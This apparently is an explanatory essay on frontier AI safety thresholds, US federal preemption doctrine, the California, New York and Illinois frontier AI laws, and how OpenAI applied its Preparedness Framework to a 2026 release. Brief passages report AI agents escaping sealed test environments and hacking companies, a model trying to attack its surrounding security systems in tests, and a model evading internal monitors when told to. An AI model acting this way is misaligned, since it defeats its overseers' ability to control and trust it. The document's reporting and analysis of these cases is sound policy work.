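# Federal and State Safety Thresholds for Frontier AI, and Who Sets the Operative Standard

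## What a safety threshold is and how American law ranks federal and state rules

A safety threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is a line, in a law or a company's own policy, that changes what an AI developer must do. A company is mostly free to train and release a model below the line, but for a model above it, the company may have to test the model, publish a safety plan, report accidents, add safeguards or withhold the model. Most thresholds concern frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop. American laws and bills on the subject generally define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

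Several bodies in the United States now set safety thresholds for frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the authorities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary", with the binding rules coming from the states and from sector-specific laws. Developers also set their own thresholds. A single model can therefore be subject to several thresholds, and its developer needs to know which one is the operative standard, meaning the threshold it must meet at a given time to avoid a legal or practical consequence. That depends partly on what kind of threshold each body has set, and partly on the constitutional rules that rank federal law above state law.

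### Four kinds of threshold

A coverage threshold uses a countable measure, such as computing power, revenue or spending, to determine which models or companies a law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while Executive Order 14110, a 2023 presidential order no longer in force, set its reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Crossing such a threshold brings a model's developer under the law but does not necessarily mean the model is dangerous.

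A harm threshold sets how large a harm must be before the law treats the risk of it as catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a model helped someone disable the hospitals of a large city, the harm might reach that threshold, but helping a thief empty one bank account would fall far below it.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. An example would be the ability to give someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Developers measure a model's abilities with structured tests called evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework with such thresholds, and crossing one triggers stronger security and deployment controls.

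An acceptability standard is the rule for deciding whether the risk left after safeguards is low enough. Suppose a model has crossed the bioweapons threshold and its developer has added filters, monitoring and tighter security. A numerical standard might permit release only if the estimated chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million per year (an illustrative figure). A looser standard might require only that the safeguards be reasonable.

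Researchers do not all divide the subject this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes risk, capability and compute thresholds by what they measure and what they are for, and reserves the term "risk threshold" for a line that combines the likelihood and severity of harm. The risk categories in the EU's AI Act do not meet that definition. The paper also argues that a capability threshold can itself be a criterion for accepting risk. This is partly right, since a developer that promises never to release a model above some level of capability has in effect declared the risk beyond that level unacceptable. But a developer can usually still release a model that crosses a capability threshold if it adds safeguards, so it seems better to separate the threshold from the later judgment about whether the risk is acceptable.

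Two governments can agree on one kind of threshold and differ on another. Suppose a state and the federal government share a coverage threshold, models above 10^26 operations, and a harm threshold, a catastrophe of more than 50 deaths. The state tolerates a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in 10,000, but the federal government tolerates only one in a million. A model with an estimated yearly risk of one in 100,000 would then pass under state law and fail under federal law. A claim that a federal bill "matches" California's threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of threshold.

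### What 10^26 operations means

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using a very large body of text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, mostly multiplications and additions. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. By that rule, a model with one trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) after about 17 trillion tokens.

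The figure is a total number of operations, not a speed. The abbreviations are easy to confuse (FLOP for floating-point operations, FLOPS for operations per second), and even *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds in operations per second. Speed affects only how long a training run lasts. Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters with very fast networking and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters fall short of their peak speed, so several weeks is more realistic.

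*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three practical reasons legislators are drawn to compute: large training runs are detectable because they need physical sites that draw a lot of power; governments can cut off access to advanced chips; and the number of operations can serve as a measurable proxy for capability. A developer can also estimate that number before training begins, when no one can yet test the model's capabilities.

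Training compute is still a proxy for capability, and a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months. At that pace, compute grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about 20 months. Capability can also rise without more compute, through better data, better optimisation or new model designs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore suggests that compute works best as an initial filter for models that need closer evaluation.

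According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report. A developer might also stay under a threshold by splitting a training run between sites, or by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. These weaknesses seem tolerable in a coverage threshold, where the worst result is that the wrong companies have to assess their risks. They would be much more serious if compute were the test of whether a model was safe to release.

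### The Supremacy Clause and the forms of preemption

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it. Lawyers call the resulting displacement of state law preemption. The clause does not rank one state's law above another's, so a developer that falls under both California's and New York's laws has to follow both.

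A federal law does not automatically displace state laws on the same subject. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for legislators, explains that the Supreme Court looks above all to what Congress intended. The Court has often presumed that federal law leaves the states' traditional powers over health and safety intact unless Congress clearly meant otherwise. It has applied this presumption unevenly, however, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a federal statute contains an explicit preemption clause. Lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly that suggestion applies.

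Such a clause produces express preemption, the most direct form. For example, the federal statute on medical devices bars any state requirement that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Small differences in wording can greatly change how much state law a clause preempts. Adkins and colleagues recount that the Court normally reads a ban on state "requirements" as covering lawsuits under the common law, the judge-made rules that let injured people claim damages. But it read a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety as leaving those lawsuits untouched. A clause preempting state AI "requirements" could therefore remove more state law than one preempting state AI "laws and regulations", even if its sponsors thought the two meant the same thing.

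Preemption can also be implied. Under field preemption, federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states may not add any rules, even ones compatible with the federal rules. Nuclear safety is one such field. Courts are reluctant to infer field preemption, and long or intricate federal rules are not enough by themselves to establish it. Conflict preemption, the other implied form, applies when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals.

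### A difference is not yet a conflict

Suppose one law gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and another gives it 72 hours. A developer that files the required reports within 72 hours complies with both. Similarly, if one law requires two safety tests and another requires those two and a third, a developer that runs all three complies with both. When meeting the stricter rule also satisfies the other, the stricter rule becomes the operative standard in practice, and no court has to choose between them.

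The Supreme Court's standard example of a true conflict between federal and state law involves avocados. If federal law forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil, and a state forbade the sale of avocados with less than 8%, no avocado could be lawfully sold in that state. Deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours don't conflict in this way, because a developer that acts within 72 hours meets both. An equivalent conflict for AI would arise if, say, a federal order forbade a developer to disclose a flaw in its model for 30 days and a state law required disclosure within 15.

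*PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case, is a real example of impossibility. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide, a digestive drug, for several years, and both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe neurological disorder. They sued the manufacturers under Minnesota and Louisiana law, which required a stronger warning than the label carried. Federal rules required a generic drug's label to match the brand-name drug's label at all times. A manufacturer that strengthened its warning would have broken federal law, and according to the plaintiffs, one that left it unchanged would have broken state law. The Court held, five to four, that federal law preempted the claims.

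The two women replied that the companies could have asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, for help in getting the brand-name label changed, and had not even tried. The Court called this a fair argument but rejected it. It held that the test is whether a company "could independently do under federal law what state law requires of it", and a company that needs a federal agency's permission and assistance does not meet that test. In a 2013 case about another generic drug, *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett*, the Court also rejected the argument that a manufacturer could obey both laws by taking its product off the market. That point could matter for AI, since a developer can nearly always comply with both federal and state law by not releasing its model. If a state required a safeguard that federal law forbade, the state could not save its rule by arguing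 that the developer was free to withhold the model.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court had reached the opposite result on facts that look very similar. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected the antinausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein and some of it entered an artery. The FDA-approved label warned about gangrene but not specifically about that method of injection, and a Vermont jury found it inadequate. Wyeth argued that it could not have changed an approved label, but a federal regulation allowed brand-name manufacturers like Wyeth to strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. There was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the change. The Court called impossibility "a demanding defense" and let the verdict stand, because federal approval of the label did not prohibit a stronger warning.

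The Court admitted in 2011 that, from the plaintiffs' point of view, the difference between the two results "makes little sense", because their claims would have survived if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug. The legal difference was how much freedom each federal scheme left the company. A federal AI law that prescribed the exact safeguards for every model would put developers in the position of the generic manufacturers. If the law instead set minimum safeguards and left developers free to do more, they would be in Wyeth's position, and stricter state rules would be much more likely to survive.

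### When a state rule defeats a federal purpose

Federal law can override a state rule even when it is easy to obey both. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), reproduced on FindLaw, Alexis Geier sued under District of Columbia law after she was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that Honda should have installed one. Federal law would have allowed Honda to do so, but the federal safety standard of the time required passive restraints, devices such as airbags that work without any action by the occupant, in only some new cars, starting with 10% of the 1987 models.

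The Department of Transportation chose that low figure deliberately. Drivers had earlier rebelled against a device that in effect forced them to buckle up before the car would start, and the department feared a similar backlash if it required airbags in every car. It wanted to phase in several kinds of restraint so that costs could fall and data could accumulate on what worked. A state-law duty to install airbags at once would have defeated that plan. Five of the nine justices held that federal law preempted Geier's claim.

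The decisive factor in *Geier* seems to have been that the department had considered the stricter rule and rejected it for safety reasons. Adkins and colleagues contrast the case with *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), in which a federal standard let carmakers choose between two types of rear seat belt. That choice reflected fairly minor concerns about design and cost, so the Court did not regard it as a significant federal objective and allowed a lawsuit demanding one of the two types to proceed.

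A developer could meet both a 72-hour state reporting deadline and a 15-day federal one, so the two rules don't conflict on grounds of impossibility. But if Congress had chosen 15 days so that developers would investigate before reporting and regulators would not be overwhelmed by false alarms, a court might find that the shorter state deadline obstructed that purpose. If Congress had meant 15 days only as an outer limit, the state rule would probably stand.

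This branch of the law is less settled than the rest. The Court has warned judges against a "freewheeling" search for tension between state laws and federal goals. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects the doctrine altogether, arguing that it lets courts strike down state laws for conflicting with purposes not stated in a statute's text. Justice Neil Gorsuch has joined his call to abandon it, but as of 2023 theirs was a minority view.

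### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

A floor is a federal minimum that leaves stricter state rules in force. A ceiling is a federal rule that bars states from requiring more. A requirement to test every frontier model before release, for example, is a floor if states may add further tests and a ceiling if they may not. A federal rule can also set both the minimum and the most that states may require, so that developers face a single national standard.

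In *Wyeth* the company argued that FDA approval of a label set both a floor and a ceiling. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the history contradicted this. Congress had known for 70 years that patients were suing drug companies under state law, and it had enacted an express preemption clause for medical devices in 1976, but it never did so for prescription drugs. For most of that time, the FDA had also treated its labelling standards as a floor that states could exceed.

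Congress can make its intention plainer with a savings clause, a provision that lists the state laws a federal statute leaves untouched. Under some broad clauses, nothing in the statute preempts a given category of state law. Others preserve state laws except where they are "inconsistent" with the federal one. A few of those also provide that a state law is not inconsistent merely because it protects consumers better, which makes clear that the federal standard is a floor.

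A savings clause can protect less than it appears to. The car safety statute in *Geier* provided that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Because of this clause, the Court held that the statute's express preemption clause did not reach Geier's lawsuit. The savings clause would also have protected a claim seeking more safety than a federal minimum. The government's example was a lawsuit over missing antilock brakes, where the federal brake standard was only a minimum. But the Court held that the ordinary rules on conflict still applied, and the airbag claim failed under them. A savings clause in an AI statute would need equally close reading, because a state law might survive the express preemption clause and still be preempted as an obstacle to the federal law's goals.

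All of this assumes a federal rule with the power to preempt state law. Acts of Congress have that power, and so do regulations that agencies issue under authority from Congress, such as the restraint standard in *Geier*. Whether a presidential order or an agency's statement of opinion can preempt state law is much more contested. In July 2025, Congress declined to enact a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes the survival of those laws to that refusal and to the absence of any other federal measure that preempts them.

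## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has so far left states free to regulate frontier AI, and three have done so. California enacted its law in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025, then rewrote its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Illinois enacted its law, which uses much of the same text, in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires outside audits.

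All three laws use the same coverage thresholds and the same harm threshold. Each requires the largest developers to write their own capability thresholds, publish them and keep to them. None of the laws sets a capability threshold itself, or any standard for acceptable risk. New York's law originally banned the release of models that were too dangerous, but the 2026 amendments removed the ban.

### What California's SB 53 requires

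In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, he then convened a working group to suggest a different approach, and SB 53 followed in 2025. The bill became weaker as it advanced. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement, and late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and Newsom approved it on September 29, 2025.

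California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training can bring an existing model above the threshold. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the duties and all the civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model but had less than $500 million in revenue would still have to publish a basic report on the model and report critical safety incidents.

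SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Deaths caused by a model's harmful medical advice to thousands of people would fall outside the definition because they would not come from a single incident involving one of these behaviours. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information already public in much the same form.

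The statute's central duty is for large developers to publish a frontier AI framework. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model. Each developer sets its own thresholds. The framework has legal force because a developer that fails to follow it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

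Suppose a company promises in its framework that two outside teams will test a model's biological safeguards before release, then releases the model after only one team has tested them. The state's attorney general can sue, even though no law required two teams. The company could instead have changed its framework to require one team. It would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it would not have needed anyone's approval.

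Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in a report that accompanies each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements on these matters, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

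Developers must report critical safety incidents, a narrower category than the name suggests. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

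New York and Illinois use the same definition. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentions several cases in which AI agents escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If such an escape hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the definition describes.

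### The release ban that New York removed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after legislators had agreed to amend it. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) describes the version she signed, which measured developers by spending rather than revenue. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing, as well as smaller models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

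The signed version also contained the release ban. A developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as the law firm Orrick explains in *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damages.

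The ban was an acceptability standard, and neither California nor Illinois has enacted an equivalent. It would have allowed the state to argue that a model was too dangerous to release even if the developer had fully followed its own safety documents. It is less clear how much the ban would have achieved, because "unreasonable" sets no numerical threshold. Courts would have had to work out its meaning case by case, probably after a release. MultiState also describes the ban as applying to models that the developer determines to be too risky. If courts had read it that way, developers would have kept much of the decision about what to release.

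Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She was writing about the bill as a whole, but her objection applies particularly well to the release ban, because a developer would have had no reliable way of knowing in advance whether a given level of risk was lawful.

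The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, repealed and replaced the whole article. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes its revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk from California. It drops the rule on distilled models, so a distilled model now seems to count as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. That leaves developers free to use distillation to stay under the compute threshold. The new text keeps the original bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

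Nothing in the new text forbids a release because of the risk it poses. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, or for publishing one that skips a required topic, but not for choosing a lenient threshold. The remaining prohibition bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

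The law now takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, around March 19, 2026, so the release ban may formally have been in force for about a week before the amendments replaced it.

### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, when incident reporting and registration begin (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028. The delay for frameworks will make little practical difference to large developers, because California already requires them to publish one.

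Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor with demonstrated competence, including access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must provide whatever materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published safety documents, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

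The auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is safe enough. If a framework allowed a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and the developer kept to it, the auditor would have to report compliance. The audit still seems valuable because regulators in California and New York mostly see what a developer chooses to write about itself. An auditor with access to internal records is much more likely to notice that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

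### The three laws compared

The table compares the final text of each law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028) |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
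| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
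| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who sues for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| A federal standard can replace | Incident-reporting rules | Incident-reporting rules | The whole Act |

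Deadlines for reporting incidents are the clearest example of a stricter state rule becoming the operative standard. Suppose that in February 2027 a developer learns that thieves have stolen a model's weights and used them to attack a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. If other patients are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Within 72 hours, it must report to DIGIT in New York and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. California allows 15 days but requires nearly the same facts, so the developer would have little reason to wait.

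In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can also start before the developer is sure what happened, once it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, therefore advises companies not to assume they can finish investigating before they report.

New York's regulator, DIGIT, has the most room to add requirements. It may write rules to implement the RAISE Act, and it may consider extra reporting or publication duties that would help safety and transparency. New York's requirements could therefore grow without another vote in the legislature, although DIGIT probably could not use its power to implement a disclosure law to bring back the release ban. California and Illinois protect employees who report catastrophic risks, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

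New York has spent the autumn preparing to enforce its law. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler. By late November the state had opened a registration portal for large developers, and the attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit. The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists are to test AI systems independently. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

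Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois legislators wanted to help create a national standard driven by the states, and that they estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. A White House official told Spangler that the country risked "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". "Conflicting" seems wrong for these three laws, because a developer can obey all of them by reporting within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and registering in New York and Illinois. But the developer has to file similar papers with several agencies and pay fees to two of them. This burden would grow if more states joined or if New York's rules moved away from the shared text.

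No other state appears to have enacted a comparable frontier law by early December 2026. A Utah bill failed. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which surveyed the state rules in November, lists only California, New York and Illinois.

### How a state can accept a federal standard

Each of the three laws lets a developer comply by following a federal standard that the state has approved. In California, this option applies to the rules on reporting critical safety incidents and works in six steps.

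1. The Office of Emergency Services finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document that qualifies. Its standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require reports to California.
2. The office adopts a regulation that designates the federal document. The statute permits this but does not require it.
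3. A developer that prefers the federal standard declares to the office that it intends to comply that way.
4. The developer then counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
5. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
6. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes its regulation. The office must revoke the regulation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

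Federal guidance is normally advice, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Under the fifth step, however, the guidance would bind a developer once California had designated it and the developer had opted in. California's attorney general could presumably seek the usual penalty for a breach. Opting in could also leave a developer worse off. If the federal deadline were ten days, a developer that reported on the twelfth day would violate California law, even though the state's ordinary deadline is 15 days.

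New York's clause is nearly identical, but a developer that opts in must send DIGIT a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities. New York also measures equivalence against its own 72-hour rule, so a federal standard with a ten-day deadline could qualify in California but would probably fail in New York. In both states the clause replaces only the incident rules, so the developer would still have to publish a framework and submit its summaries of internal risk.

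Illinois offers developers broader protection than California or New York, but under stricter conditions. A developer that follows a designated federal standard counts as complying with the whole Act, not just its incident provisions. To qualify, the federal standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act and require independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's own. The agency "shall" designate standards that qualify, so it seems to have less discretion than its counterparts in the other two states. If a federal standard stops qualifying, the agency must update its guidance, but the Act does not state that developers who have already opted in lose their protection.

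A separate bill from February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was much more permissive. It would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. An agency agreement is not enough by itself under SB 315, which requires a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets all of its conditions.

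No state appears to have designated a federal standard yet. The reporting page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, directs developers to the state's own portal and lists no federal alternative. The National Law Review's guide to New York's law also mentions none, and the Illinois Act is not yet in force. Congress has not enacted incident-reporting or audit rules for frontier models, so states have little to designate.

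These clauses could make a federal standard operative without preemption, but the states would set the conditions. A federal rule much weaker than the state's own would not qualify, and the state's attorney general would keep the power to sue. If Congress instead preempted the state rules, developers would not need the state's permission to follow the federal standard, and the conditions in these clauses would no longer protect a stricter state rule.

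### Federal preemption, local ordinances and federal contracts

SB 53 also provides that it does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This mostly restates the Supremacy Clause, which would have the same effect anyway. The words "to the extent" are consistent with the Act's severability clause, which keeps the rest of the Act in force if a court strikes down one part. If a federal law displaced only California's incident deadlines, for example, the duty to publish a framework would remain.

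California could also follow a federal change in the coverage threshold. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Its recommendations must align with any definition in federal law or regulation, if that definition is consistent with the Act's purposes. If Congress moved the compute threshold to 10^27 operations, the department would have to consider recommending the same number. The change would not be automatic, because the department only advises the legislature.

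California's SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of these developers have offices, could not require them to test their models for biological weapons risks, but it could still regulate how its police use facial recognition. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, which appears to bar local rules about those models on any subject. New York's RAISE Act has no similar clause.

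Only California's law has a clause on federal contracts. Where a duty under SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails. For example, a defence contract might forbid a developer to reveal anything about a classified version of its model. If that version were involved in a critical safety incident, the developer would not have to report the incident to California, but its other duties, including those for its other models, would continue. The word "strictly" suggests that inconvenience or extra cost would not be enough.

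This concession is still unusual, because a contract term does not ordinarily displace state law by itself. Here, a federal agency and a company could set aside part of a state safety law by agreeing to terms that the public might never see. The Act does not define "contract", so it is unclear whether a voluntary agreement to let a federal agency test a model would count. If it did, a confidentiality term in that agreement could excuse a developer from disclosing the test results in California.

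## Risk thresholds that developers write for themselves

The three state laws define catastrophic harm but let each developer choose its own capability thresholds, tests and responses. They then require the developer to follow them. A company's document can therefore become the operative standard for its models, as it already has in California.

### From the statute to a release decision

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good case to follow because the company published its reasoning at most of the stages leading up to the release. The case begins with SB 53, which counts some cyberattacks as catastrophic but does not specify what level of hacking ability makes a model capable of one.

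OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) supplies that level. It has two thresholds for cyberattack, High and Critical. The Critical threshold refers to zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
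| During development | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a much higher bar than California's definition of catastrophe. An attack that did $5 billion in damage would be well over California's $1 billion threshold but far below OpenAI's. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work covers many smaller harms. Its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has separate risk tiers for cyber offence and a section on critical safety incidents, which suggests that the company wrote it with state and European law in mind. Still, a capability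 threshold designed around the larger harm could miss a model that is capable of catastrophe under California's definition.

The next step is evaluation. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 1, gives the evidence it used to decide the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.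 OpenAI based its decision on all the evidence rather than on any single score, as its framework requires.

Before OpenAI releases a model, a group of its leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough and released Astra on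 September 3, initially limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

"Sufficiently minimize" is an acceptability standard without a number. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate would have failed a 95% requirement, but OpenAI's framework set no minimum, and SB 53 gives the state no power to set one or to object that Astra's rate is too low. The framework also allows models at the same threshold to be released very differently. In November, OpenAI rated a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical too, but released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

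OpenAI's own findings also determined when its strictest rule applied. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards, and in 2025 it had not specified any. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in the summer and a longer hold on its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it formally classed Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. A regulator could ask whether the halt should have been complete from August 7, but the framework does not clearly cover a model that might be Critical.

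### How Google and Anthropic approach the same problem

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also bases its thresholds on capability. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigations. In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels for some types of risk. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that the company applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, and that its assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Google, like OpenAI, makes that decision itself. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the latest version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment and its limited external accountability.

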